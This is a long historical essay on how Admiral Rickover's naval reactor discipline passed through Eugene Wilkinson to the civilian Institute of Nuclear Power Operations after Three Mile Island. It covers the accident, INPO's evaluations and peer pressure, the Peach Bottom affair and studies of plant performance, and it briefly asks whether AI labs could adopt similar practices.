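# Admiral Eugene Wilkinson and INPO: how naval reactor discipline reached civilian nuclear power, and whether AI labs could follow

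## How the Navy ran its reactors, and Wilkinson's part in it (1948–1974)

Vice Admiral Eugene P. Wilkinson (1918–2013) of the US Navy commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, USS Nautilus. In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, he became the first head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear utilities fund to set operating standards and inspect one another's plants. His case comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because he took habits formed in a military programme into private industry, and some people hope that AI companies could acquire similar ones. Whether they could depends a good deal on what those habits were and how many of them only a navy could have sustained.

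In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat, water carries the heat away, and the heat makes steam that turns turbines. The operator has to keep the heat produced in balance with the heat removed. He watches temperatures and pressures, moves the control rods that slow the reaction, runs the pumps, and works out from instruments what is happening inside a vessel nobody can look into. He has to keep the fuel cooled even after the reactor is shut down, because radioactive decay goes on producing heat for days and the fuel can still melt if the cooling fails.

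In a submarine, all this happens a short walk from where the crew sleeps. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the engineer who started the Navy's nuclear programme in the late 1940s and still ran it thirty years later, described the other difficulties to a congressional subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979). Unlike a power station, a ship has no grid to pick up the load when its plant shuts down. Naval reactors have to change power much faster than civilian ones and survive the shocks of battle, and the crew must be able to make repairs at sea. After a scram (an emergency shutdown) under water with an enemy nearby, the crew cannot surface and start again. Rickover thought this danger was useful, because people whose lives depend on the plant feel differently about learning to run it.

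### Rickover's method

Rickover built Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the Navy's reactors from design to disposal. By 1979 he oversaw 153 reactors, including those on 127 ships and at one civilian power station, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania. He told Congress that the ships had accumulated more than 1,800 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. That claim did not cover the loss of the nuclear submarine Thresher, which sank in April 1963 with everyone aboard.

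Much of the method depended on making one person responsible. Rickover held a single position that covered both the Navy's side of the work and the Atomic Energy Commission's, the AEC being the civilian agency then in charge of American reactor development. He did not want separate chiefs for research, construction, training and repair, because he believed that when several people share a responsibility, none of them is responsible. His test was whether you could point to the one person who answered for a failure after it happened. On board ship, that person was the commanding officer.

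Congress helped protect this arrangement. Rickover said that Congress had always supported him, but that the Navy and the Defense Department had been less consistent. A submarine officer who had served under Rickover went further in the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), writing that Congress was the real source of Rickover's power. When the Navy tried to end his career in 1953 by passing him over for promotion, the Senate held up the whole list of new admirals until a special board promoted him.

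Rickover asked for caution in design from the first drawing, because a reactor that starts out with thin margins needs extra systems to make up for them, and each extra system can fail too. His engineers planned for the worst credible circumstances instead of the average ones. They chose materials and coolants with a known history, duplicated equipment so that one failure would not stop the plant, and aimed for a reactor that would withstand expected disturbances without anyone having to act at once. They also kept automatic control to a minimum and relied on the operator. Rickover gave one example of the extra weight this caution required. He refused to take 100 tons of radiation shielding out of a typical submarine, because doing so would have made it only two per cent lighter and raised the crew's exposure to ten times its level.

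Because the design relied on operators, it mattered who they were. By 1979 nearly all new nuclear officers came straight from the Naval Academy or a civilian college, and each had interviews with Rickover's senior staff and then with Rickover. He defended the practice by arguing that college grades had lost their meaning and that some people who could pass any course were still unfit to run a reactor at sea. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, the interviews were displays of dominance, full of invective, that seldom touched on nuclear engineering, and the candidates Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. It is hard to say what the interviews achieved without knowing how the rejected candidates would have performed.

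The schooling that followed took a year. The first six months covered theory, with about 700 hours in the classroom, an exam roughly every ten days, and no multiple-choice questions. Students spent the next six months at a prototype, a working reactor on land of the same kind as those at sea. Rickover would not accept a simulator, because an instructor can always put the switch back and the student learns that mistakes have no consequences. Students traced the pipes by hand, drew the systems from memory, and collected about a thousand signatures from instructors. They also ran the plant under supervision and were graded on each period of duty, or "watch". At one prototype an officer stood about 180 hours of training watches, 70 per cent of them in jobs other than the one he was qualifying for. To pass, an officer had to satisfy every member of a three-person board that watched him run the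 plant, and then every member of an oral board. Passing meant that the plant's manager was willing to take responsibility for the reactor with this person in charge of it. About 12 per cent of officers and 20 per cent of enlisted men failed the year's academic work.

After passing, each graduate had to qualify again on his own ship. An officer who supervised the plant had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month or lose his place on the list. Every operator also requalified completely every two years, however often he had been on duty, on the assumption that knowledge decays. Future captains went back to Naval Reactors for thirteen weeks, and Rickover personally approved their results.

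Operators worked from detailed written procedures, which the Navy strictly enforced. Their training also taught them the reasons behind the procedures. Before a student started a pump, the instructor would ask what each step was for and what would happen if he left it out. Rickover wanted an operator trained so that "he knows not only what he is doing, but why". People who knew the design wrote the manuals, which changed constantly as faults turned up, so that a lesson from one plant reached all of them.

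Rickover had crews examined rather than rely on their captains' word. His staff examined the crew of every new or refuelled ship before the reactor first started up, and he gave the permission to start. Each crew was then examined every year. From 1967, special boards attached to the Atlantic and Pacific fleets carried out these yearly examinations, and by 1979 they were doing more than 180 a year of ships and their support facilities. A former captain of a nuclear ship led each team, with three former engineer officers. They spent two to five days aboard watching emergency drills, questioning operators and inspecting the machinery, then graded the ship and noted whether it was getting better or worse. Rickover discussed the result with the captain by telephone. Inspectors also carried out "monitor watches", often at night, observing for at least two hours, which was long enough for the crew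 to forget about them and work normally.

Captains also had to report every equipment fault, operating difficulty and departure from procedure directly to Rickover, without waiting for an inspector, and explain the cause and what they had done about it. Rickover said he read every report, and that properly investigating small failures had often led to changes that prevented serious ones. His representatives in shipyards and at the prototypes wrote to him weekly, which earned them the name "Rickover's spies". In a September 1979 magazine article, which Yang reprints in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*, Rickover said such reports should give the problem in plain English, the action under way, and the help needed from him. He distrusted management information systems, which he thought let managers avoid the drudgery of finding things out. He also warned in the article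 against hoping that things will work out despite evidence to the contrary, a temptation he thought strongest in people who had put years into a project.

### Could anyone copy part of it?

Rickover told Congress about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down. The admiral asked him for the procedure Naval Reactors used to identify faulty equipment and got it, but it did not solve his problem. "Each element depends on all the other elements," Rickover said, and anyone who picked out one as the key would fail. He made the same point about training, saying that nobody could keep the pieces they liked and discard the ones that were too hard.

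This claim is about partial copying, and Rickover did not say that only the Navy could do it. He said expressly that his methods for choosing and training people might not be the only way, but that they had worked in the naval programme and he knew of nothing better. Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress* records that when a senator asked him in 1982 whether civilian reactors could be operated safely, he answered, "Absolutely, sir." So an outsider could presumably alter the parts, provided that the altered parts still supported one another. An inspection does little good if the inspectors don't understand the machinery, and neither does a fault report that reaches nobody with the power to stop work.

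Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because Rickover's only evidence was the story of the admiral and one programme, which he ran himself. He never removed any part of the programme to see what would happen, so its success doesn't show which parts were necessary. The interviews seem to me the part most likely to have been unnecessary.

 

Even so, one section of the statement drew particular notice from Hendrie (1979), chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator of civilian reactors. Twelve days after the hearing, he wrote to thank Rickover and singled out the section on operator training. The letter did not set policy, but training was also the part that outsiders could most easily imagine adopting.

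People now tend to call what Rickover built a "safety culture", meaning the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation's people treat safety when no rule or inspector compels them. The term became common only after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and it fits the early nuclear Navy awkwardly, because a nuclear ship had so many rules and inspectors that it is hard to tell how its crew would have behaved without them. The Navy probably came closest to finding out through its long night-time monitor watches.

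### Wilkinson in the nuclear Navy

Wilkinson came up through the Navy by an unusual route, without attending the Naval Academy. He lost both parents in infancy, grew up with his grandparents, and taught chemistry in San Diego before serving in submarines during the Second World War and winning the Silver Star. After the war he was deciding between the Navy and a return to graduate study when Rickover offered him both. From 1948 to 1950 he worked on the new reactor programme at the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories and in the Atomic Energy Commission's office near Pittsburgh, then returned to sea to command conventional submarines. The Naval Submarine League's *Vice Admiral Eugene P. Wilkinson Obituary* quotes Rickover's biographer Francis Duncan, who wrote that Rickover picked Wilkinson for Nautilus partly because he was "free from the deadly embrace of tradition".

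Nautilus entered service on 30 September 1954, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Before taking her out, Wilkinson insisted that the crew have four days alone on the ship at the dock to check the systems and their own readiness. On 17 January 1955 she left the yard at Groton, Connecticut, and he sent the signal "Underway on nuclear power". He commanded her until 1957. From 1959 to 1963 he commanded the cruiser Long Beach, the Navy's first nuclear-powered surface ship. Then, as a rear admiral, he directed the submarine warfare division in Washington, where he oversaw the start of SubSafe, the Navy's programme to prevent another loss like that of the submarine Thresher. He then spent three years as chief of staff of US forces in Japan. He led the Atlantic submarine force from 1970, and was deputy chief of naval operations for submarine warfare from 1972 until he retired in 1974.

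Wilkinson and Rickover stayed friends until Rickover died, but they handled people differently. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, Rickover's tools included fear and invective, and the people who dealt with him in industry largely hated him. A story Wilkinson told in 1955 gives some idea of his own manner. On the first voyage of Nautilus, Rickover took a turn at the controls and, after finishing a planned manoeuvre, ordered the submarine to the bottom at full speed. Wilkinson had to countermand all the admiral's orders immediately, which he called "rather embarrassing". He told the story as a joke, but it also illustrates Rickover's own rule that the captain answered for the ship, whoever was giving orders.

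Other evidence of his manner comes mostly from admirers. Winters (2024), in *Honoring Dennis Wilkinson on the 106th anniversary of his birth*, credits him with improving relations with his Japanese colleagues, many of whom became lifelong friends. An earlier tribute, Nuclear News' *Ann Winters* (2018), reports that people often called him a cowboy and a maverick. Winters is his biographer and worked at INPO for three decades, so some warmth is to be expected.

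While in Washington, Wilkinson initiated the fleet examining boards, which began work a few months after he left for Japan. Until then, Rickover's own staff had carried out the yearly examinations. Rickover still saw every result, but serving naval officers now came aboard to judge the captain, led by one who had once held the same job.

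## Three Mile Island and the institute Wilkinson built (1979–1984)

Wilkinson had been out of the Navy for nearly five years when, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water and overheated. Metropolitan Edison, a subsidiary of General Public Utilities (GPU), ran the station, and Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactor. Much of what INPO later set out to do corresponds to failures at the plant that morning or in the months before.

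### The accident

The plant had two separate water circuits. High pressure kept the water in the first circuit liquid as it carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators. There the heat boiled the water in the second circuit, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with steam at the top and water below, controlled the pressure in the first circuit. The operators also used the tank's water level to judge how full the whole circuit was. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

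At 36 seconds past four in the morning, the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped, probably because of a fault in water-purifying equipment that had given trouble before. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The water in the first circuit grew hotter and expanded, the relief valve opened as it should, and a few seconds later the reactor scrammed. This stopped fission and left only the heat of radioactive decay, about 6 per cent of what fission had been producing. Thirteen seconds into the event, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

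A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. The light did not show the valve's actual position. Metropolitan Edison had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

Within minutes more than a hundred alarms were going off. The crew also had a second fault to find, because backup pumps for the steam generators had started but two closed valves blocked their water. A yellow maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights. An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay made no real difference to the outcome, but it took attention the crew needed elsewhere.

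Two minutes in, the pressure in the first circuit dropped sharply, and two emergency pumps automatically began forcing in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressuriser kept rising. Instructors had taught the operators not to let the circuit "go solid", or fill completely with water, because the pressure then becomes hard to control and may damage the equipment. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, took the rising level to mean there was too much water. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps came on, he shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

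Five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure was low enough for water in the reactor to start boiling, and the steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser. The pressuriser looked full while the core was running dry. The panel displayed temperature and pressure, but no instrument combined the two to warn that the water was boiling. The operators responded to the high water level by draining off still more water.

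They had other clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe leading away from it reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But that pipe had been running hot for weeks because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to leftover heat. Water was also collecting at the bottom of the containment building. Soon after five o'clock the main circulating pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam along with the water. The crew switched them off to protect them, as they had learned to do, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

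At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, two hours and 22 minutes after it began. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was uncovered, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. If the crew had left the emergency pumps running, the event would have been a minor inconvenience for the company.

President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the plant had contained most of the radiation and that the effect on physical health would be negligible. The main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental stress. The commission estimated that the accident would cost one to two billion dollars, even if the reactor could run again.

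### The warning from Davis-Besse

Something very similar had happened eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and its relief valve stuck open too. The level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the crew interfered with the emergency cooling water, apparently because they trusted the level. That time there were no serious consequences. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, later wrote about the Pennsylvania crew under the title *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Since a crew at another company had already made the same error, it is hard to put it down to a few careless men.

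A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox saw the danger and wrote a memorandum saying that the Davis-Besse operators had been lucky. He urged the company in the strongest terms to send plants clear instructions, but it sent none in the thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Relief valves had also stuck open at its plants nine times before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. When an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, asked how operators might react to a rising water level and falling pressure, Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer and never passed the concern on.

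Even a clear warning might not have reached the plant's operators. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background sorted the reports from other plants, which then took months to reach the person in the training department who was supposed to review them. The department held one two-hour class a year on problems at other plants. In the Navy, a captain had to report such a fault directly to Rickover, whose engineers could rewrite every ship's manuals. Civilian plants had plenty of reports, but nobody was responsible for making sure that a lesson from one plant changed what operators did at others.

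### Navy people without the Navy

Metropolitan Edison never asked its employees who had worked on naval reactors for permission to examine their Navy records. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island listed this among the failings of the company's training. The commission blamed the training that Metropolitan Edison and Babcock & Wilcox gave, though such employees may have brought the fear of a solid system with them from the Navy.

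That training met the government's standard. Candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average in the licensing examinations given by the regulator, the NRC. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass if his average mark was high enough. The NRC set no minimum education for operators and no qualifications for the people who taught them. Babcock & Wilcox's instructors worked without a formal syllabus and had little contact with the company's designers. Their simulator could not reproduce a rising water level with falling pressure, so nobody could have used it to practise for what happened on 28 March.

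A man who had qualified under Rickover would have found very little of Rickover's system at such a plant. No examining board had to approve him unanimously, and nobody comprehensively evaluated his work on the job. He would have had to keep up the habit of asking why each step in a procedure was there on his own initiative. Some of the Navy's contractors had also moved into civilian power. According to the Naval Submarine League, Westinghouse and General Electric, which ran Rickover's two laboratories, had started on full-scale commercial plants with the utilities by the mid-1950s. So civilian power already had some of the Navy's people and contractors, but it lacked the Navy's arrangements for examining crews and following up faults. One accident can't show how much those arrangements would have helped, but it is evidence against the idea that hiring naval veterans is enough.

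### What the commission asked for

The Kemeny Commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, reported on 30 October 1979. It agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the explanation. The commissioners thought an accident like this was bound to happen eventually, given the training, the confusing procedures, the ignored warnings and the design of the control room.

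They traced these failings to a conviction, in the industry and at the NRC, that the plants were safe enough. It had formed over years in which no member of the public had visibly come to harm. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail. Equipment dealt with such a break automatically, because people could not respond fast enough. Small leaks are much more likely, and they develop slowly enough for people to make things better or worse, but they had received far less study.

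The commissioners were also wary of relying on regulation. The NRC's rules had grown so long that complying with them took immense effort, and companies had come to treat compliance as if it were safety. For example, the NRC did not require the company's quality checks to cover the relief valve, because the valve was not officially "safety-related", and the company did not go beyond the requirement.

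The plant was also poorly managed in more ordinary ways. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Crews changed shifts without systematically checking which valves were open. In November 1978 a mechanic shut down the whole plant by tripping a switch he mistook for a light switch, and the only remedy was to put a guard over it. GPU had recognised early in 1977 that it should put one organisation in charge of operating its plants, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

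Some of the commission's recommendations would have been familiar to a naval officer. It said each plant should have a single accountable organisation with the expertise to manage design, construction, operation and emergencies together. Operators should have to pass every part of the licensing examination, graduate from training institutions accredited by the regulator, and continue training afterwards. The commission disagreed with Rickover about simulators. It wanted every utility to have one within easy reach and every operator's licence to depend on performance at it. The Navy could keep whole reactors on land for teaching, but a utility needed its reactor to produce electricity for sale and could hardly let students use it to practise handling a loss of coolant.

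The commission said that nuclear companies should "set and police" their own standards of excellence, for management as well as equipment, and arrange independent evaluations against them. They should also gather and analyse operating experience from every plant and circulate it quickly, with realistic deadlines for any changes it called for. The commission suggested that the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations might be suitable for this work.

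### The utilities choose an admiral

Those two words complicate the usual story that the utilities founded INPO because the commission told them to. INPO was formally founded in December 1979, but the industry had evidently begun setting it up before the report came out in October. The report gave the new body a public mandate and came close to defining its job.

The utilities had their own reasons to act. One company's accident had lowered confidence in the whole industry, and the United States had 72 reactors in operation and another 92 with construction permits. A second accident at the country's worst-run plant could have badly hurt the best-run companies. This shared fate gave each utility an interest in how the others behaved. Bill Lee, head of the utility Duke Power, was a key founder of INPO and became its first chairman.

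Winters (2018) writes in *Remembering the 100th Birthday of Vice Admiral Wilkinson* that others had to persuade Wilkinson, then 61, to become INPO's chief executive. The utilities probably wanted him because he had commanded *Nautilus* and *Long Beach* and had started the fleet examining boards. He could apply Rickover's standards without the utilities having to work with Rickover himself.

Wilkinson seems to have left INPO in 1984. Winters says Wilkinson led it for four years. His successor, Zack Pate, was a former submarine captain and special assistant to Rickover who left the Navy in 1980. In a letter to the historian Philip Cantelon, Pate recalls working for Wilkinson for four years just before taking over (Pate, 2015).

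### What INPO did

INPO first had to decide what a well-run plant looked like. Under Wilkinson, its staff wrote objectives and criteria for evaluating how a plant operated, which were still in use when Winters wrote in 2018. The objectives described the performance members should aim for, rather than the minimum that regulations required, and covered matters such as management that the commission thought rules had handled badly.

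INPO evaluated plants against these objectives. A team of its own staff and people from other utilities visited each plant and watched the work. The team noted strengths as well as weaknesses, so that other plants could copy what was good. The engineers borrowed from other utilities presumably also saw their own control rooms differently after looking for faults in someone else's.

INPO's sharing of operating experience dealt with the failure after Davis-Besse. Plants reported faults and near misses to INPO, which analysed them and sent the lessons to all the other plants. The analysis mattered as much as the circulation, because Three Mile Island had received reports from other plants before the accident, but only someone who understood the reactor could tell which were important.

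In its earliest days, INPO also set up a programme that let senior executives from about fourteen countries follow its work, according to Pate.

The people who did this work came largely from the Navy. By about 1990, when INPO had some 400 employees, 65 of them had served in Rickover's programme, and more than 20 of those had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser. Nine of the top eleven executives were naval veterans. These figures describe INPO several years after Wilkinson left, so they may overstate the naval presence at the start. Pate believes INPO would have existed without Rickover, but might have held meetings and published papers without fixing anything. He had worked for Rickover and then ran INPO for years, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, his claim is more plausible for INPO than a similar claim would have been for Metropolitan Edison, because the veterans at INPO were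 in charge of the checking.

### The Navy's method and INPO's

INPO's evaluation looks much like the fleet examining board's. INPO and the board both sent experienced operators to watch a crew at work and judge it by a standard higher than mere compliance. INPO also received fault reports, as the naval program had. The naval reports went to one man who could order a repair or a redesign. INPO could explain a fault to every utility in the country, but the utilities decided what to do about it.

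Rickover had also insisted that the person at the top know the technical details. In his 1979 statement to Congress, he compared the belief that someone with a management degree could run any programme to the belief that the earth is flat. INPO could not turn utility executives into reactor engineers, but it could get their attention because they made up its board. They would also have found it hard to claim later that they had not been told how nuclear plants ought to run.

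Other parts of the naval method had no equivalent at INPO. Wilkinson could not choose a power station's operators or decide when its reactor might start, as Rickover could for a ship. The utilities hired the operators, and the NRC licensed them. Rickover had also begun with a cautious design, while INPO had to take the plants as the manufacturers had built them, including their control rooms. Better training could only help operators cope with a badly arranged panel.

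The Navy's reactors also had one owner, and the captains Rickover examined had no say in whether he kept his job. INPO's members paid for it, and their executives chose its chief. No single person was responsible for American nuclear power the way Rickover was for naval reactors, so INPO could at most press each utility to take proper responsibility for its own plants.

In May 1979, Rickover refused to pass judgement on Three Mile Island. He said that the facts were not all in, that civilian plants differed significantly from naval ones, and that there might be lawsuits over who would pay. But he told Congress that the facts already released seemed to reinforce his principles.

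Four years later, Rickover was willing to judge a civilian company. GPU had moved its reactors into a separate nuclear corporation, and GPU's chairman asked him to assess it before it ran the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. In *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island* (1983), he concluded that the corporation's management had the necessary competence and integrity. GPU had commissioned the assessment, which is a reason for some caution, but Rickover was not known for sparing people's feelings. Five years after the accident, the corporation's president was Philip Clark, a Navy veteran who referred to Rickover's philosophy when explaining his own approach, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI*.

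The verdict fits Rickover's belief that civilians could run reactors safely. But GPU had strong reason to reform because it had just been through the accident, and Wilkinson had to persuade companies that had not had one. If a chief executive disliked what an INPO team found at his plant, Wilkinson could not remove him, and executives like him sat on the board that had hired Wilkinson.

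## How INPO enforced its standards, and what the record shows (1984–2026)

Pate inherited Wilkinson's difficulty in enforcing INPO's standards. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, described INPO as having no legal authority over its members and relying on peer pressure among them. That pressure depended on who else learned of an INPO team's findings.

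### Who saw a bad report

By 1991 INPO was evaluating each plant about every 17 months and giving it an overall rating. The scale now runs from 1 (best) to 4, but in the 1980s it had a fifth, lowest rating called "marginal". The public never saw the ratings, but the heads of the other utilities heard how each plant had done. Claims Journal reported in August 2010 that they met several times a year and had to attend the meeting where they discussed the evaluations. An executive with a poor plant had to explain to the others what had gone wrong and how he would fix it.

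Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors and knew less about two of its coal-fired units. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said. Excuses were probably harder to make to other executives than to an inspector, because some of those executives had dealt with the same problems at their own utilities.

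The reports also went to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities set up for themselves. It covers damage to plants and part of the cost of buying electricity while a reactor is out of action. By 1984 NEIL required at least one company to give it access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of insurance. NEIL insures essentially all the property of US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International (2019), so a company that disliked the condition had few alternatives. After heavy losses NEIL may charge each member ten times its annual premium, according to the rating agency AM Best. It had never done so by 2019, but the power gives every member a financial reason to worry about the worst plant. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers also consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor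 and at what price.

The NRC, which could close a plant, stood behind INPO. From August 1990 the NRC required its inspectors at each site to read INPO's evaluations, though they could not keep copies or base regulatory action on what they read. Utilities had to report significant safety problems to the NRC anyway, so they could not use INPO's confidentiality to hide them. INPO's only activity with a direct tie to the law is its accreditation of training programmes, which satisfies an NRC rule, as INPO executive Jeff Place explained to Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

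### Shared fate

Companies do not usually volunteer for this kind of treatment. The standard explanation of why the utilities did is that they had a shared fate, and the argument has several steps:

1. A serious accident at one plant turns the public and the government against all nuclear plants.
2. Each company therefore stands to lose from the way the worst company operates.
3. Running its own plant well does not protect a company from that loss.
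4. Government rules do not remove the danger, because a company can comply with them and still operate badly.
5. So each company gains by letting an outside body inspect it, provided that the others accept inspection too.

The first step is well supported. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan stopped an expected nuclear revival in the United States and hastened the end of nuclear power in Germany. The fifth step is weaker, because a company may want everyone else inspected and still prefer to be left alone. Shared fate therefore explains why utilities wanted an INPO better than why any one of them would obey it. Universal membership and the insurer helped. It probably also helped that most utilities at the time sold electricity at prices set by regulators, so they lost little by teaching another company to run its reactors better.

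### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what happened when a company did not respond to any of this. Pate described the history in a letter to the company's board, and Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance was declining. It told the company's top two executives that managers were unwilling to correct their staff, and that people at the plant expected head office to overrule managers who tried. INPO returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". He wrote again because the company's managers were so defensive at the meeting that followed. After operators mishandled control rods in March 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island, Pate went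 to Philadelphia to complain that the company had not trained them on similar events at other plants.

In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 over the control rods, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Later that year the NRC's chairman met Everett privately. Philadelphia Electric drew up two improvement programmes and reorganised its management. INPO raised the rating by one step.

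On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had told management first, without result. The company's own investigation collected allegations of sleeping or inattention against nearly every control-room operator. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

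INPO's teams had criticised the operators' attitudes for years, but Pate's chronology does not mention any team catching an operator asleep. Scheduled visits are a poor way to find out what people do at night. The Navy had used its monitor watches to find that out.

The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $5 million a month in replacement electricity. Everett asked INPO for help, and INPO assembled a panel of advisers from the industry. But the company's senior managers still treated the trouble as the plant's and not their own. INPO gave Peach Bottom the lowest rating again that September. When INPO's team presented further findings in October, Everett asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its interviews with staff until Pate insisted.

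Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He put the main responsibility on head office, where nobody appeared to have been held accountable, although operators and plant managers had lost their jobs. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the utilities that owned shares in the plant, and the chairman of the NRC. In reply, the company accepted full responsibility and pointed to the outsiders it had hired and the veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme it had put in charge of the site. Austin resigned on 3 February. Everett retired in April, a departure that Three Mile Island Alert attributes directly to INPO's criticism. The NRC approved a restart a year later.

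Without the shutdown order, INPO's criticism probably would not have led the board to remove the chief executive. INPO had been telling these two men much the same thing since the end of 1984, and they kept their jobs until the plant had been closed for ten months. INPO's letter probably did help decide who was held responsible for the shutdown, since the company had been content to blame the operators. But the NRC had also rejected that excuse in September.

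The NRC did not do much better on its own. It had complained about the same managers in 1986 and learned about the sleeping from whistleblowers. INPO understood the company's problems better, but the NRC could force the company to address them.

### What happened to performance

The industry's average capacity factor, the share of a plant's possible output that it delivers, rose from about 60 per cent a year after Three Mile Island to 71 per cent in 1992 and above 90 per cent in the three years before 2010. Capacity factor measures output more than safety. For example, part of the increase came from companies refuelling every 18 months instead of every 12.

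Unplanned shutdowns are a better guide, because most of them begin with a scram. A scram at high power puts equipment under severe stress, and it is also one more occasion on which a safety system might fail. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, studied 47 plants that had all opened before 1976. They took the 5,349 periods of continuous running that began at those plants between 1976 and 1991 and estimated the risk that each would end in an unplanned shutdown. Their model, slightly simplified, was:

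h(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(α + βx)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned shutdown at time t, given that the plant has run until then. The term λ₀(t) describes how that risk normally changes over a run, and the model assumes it is the same for all plants. The term x covers differences between runs, such as the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous stoppage. Each plant has its own α for each of three periods, so a change in α shows whether the plant became more or less reliable, apart from the effects of its maintenance schedule.

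Compared with 1976–79, average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91 (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 54 per cent). Risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none. Neither of Peach Bottom's reactors had a significant fall over the whole period. The improvement was greatest at plants that had started with high risk, which is consistent with pressure on the worst performers, but those plants also had more room to improve regardless of who was pressing them.

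The study cannot show how much of this INPO caused. Every US utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC began its own reforms in the same year, and David and colleagues described the NRC as leading the whole effort.

In an MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) modelled how information moves between INPO and the industry, then linked this to an existing computer model of a nuclear utility. By Camacho's account, the simulated plants had fewer unexpected shutdowns and spent more time at full output because of INPO's work. But any such model must include an assumption about how utilities learn from INPO, so it can show how INPO might have helped but not that it did.

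### Other explanations

The NRC is INPO's most serious rival for credit for the improvement in US plants. After the accident it required changes to control rooms and more training, inspected plants more often, and in the late 1980s kept several closed for years. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers separate evidence that government scrutiny matters. It finds that 1 per cent more time spent reviewing a reactor's operating licence went with about 0.4 per cent fewer reportable safety events each month once the reactor was running. That review took place before a plant opened, so it can't explain why older plants improved in the 1980s. Training may be the best example of how hard it is to divide the credit. US utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and both INPO and the NRC had pushed for better training.

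Experience must have helped as well. David and colleagues accounted for the troubles of a plant's first year but not for what its staff learned later. Still, people usually learn fastest at the beginning, and these plants improved faster after 1985 than in the years just before, so experience alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement.

Closures of weak plants explain little of this result, because the study followed the same 47 plants throughout and only one, Browns Ferry 1, did not run at all in the last period. Closures could have done more to raise the industry's average capacity factor in later years.

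Changes of ownership came too late to explain the plants' record in the 1980s. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, and the median sale was in 2001, according to Hausman's summary of her research (2014). Her full paper, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that both safety and output improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects problems in the data and methods of this line of research and finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, with no statistically significant effect before 2008. New owners may have helped raise output, but the evidence that they made plants safer is weak.

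INPO probably contributed to the improvement, because its work closely matched what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island, but nobody has managed to measure how much it contributed.

### Davis-Besse again, and the secret reports

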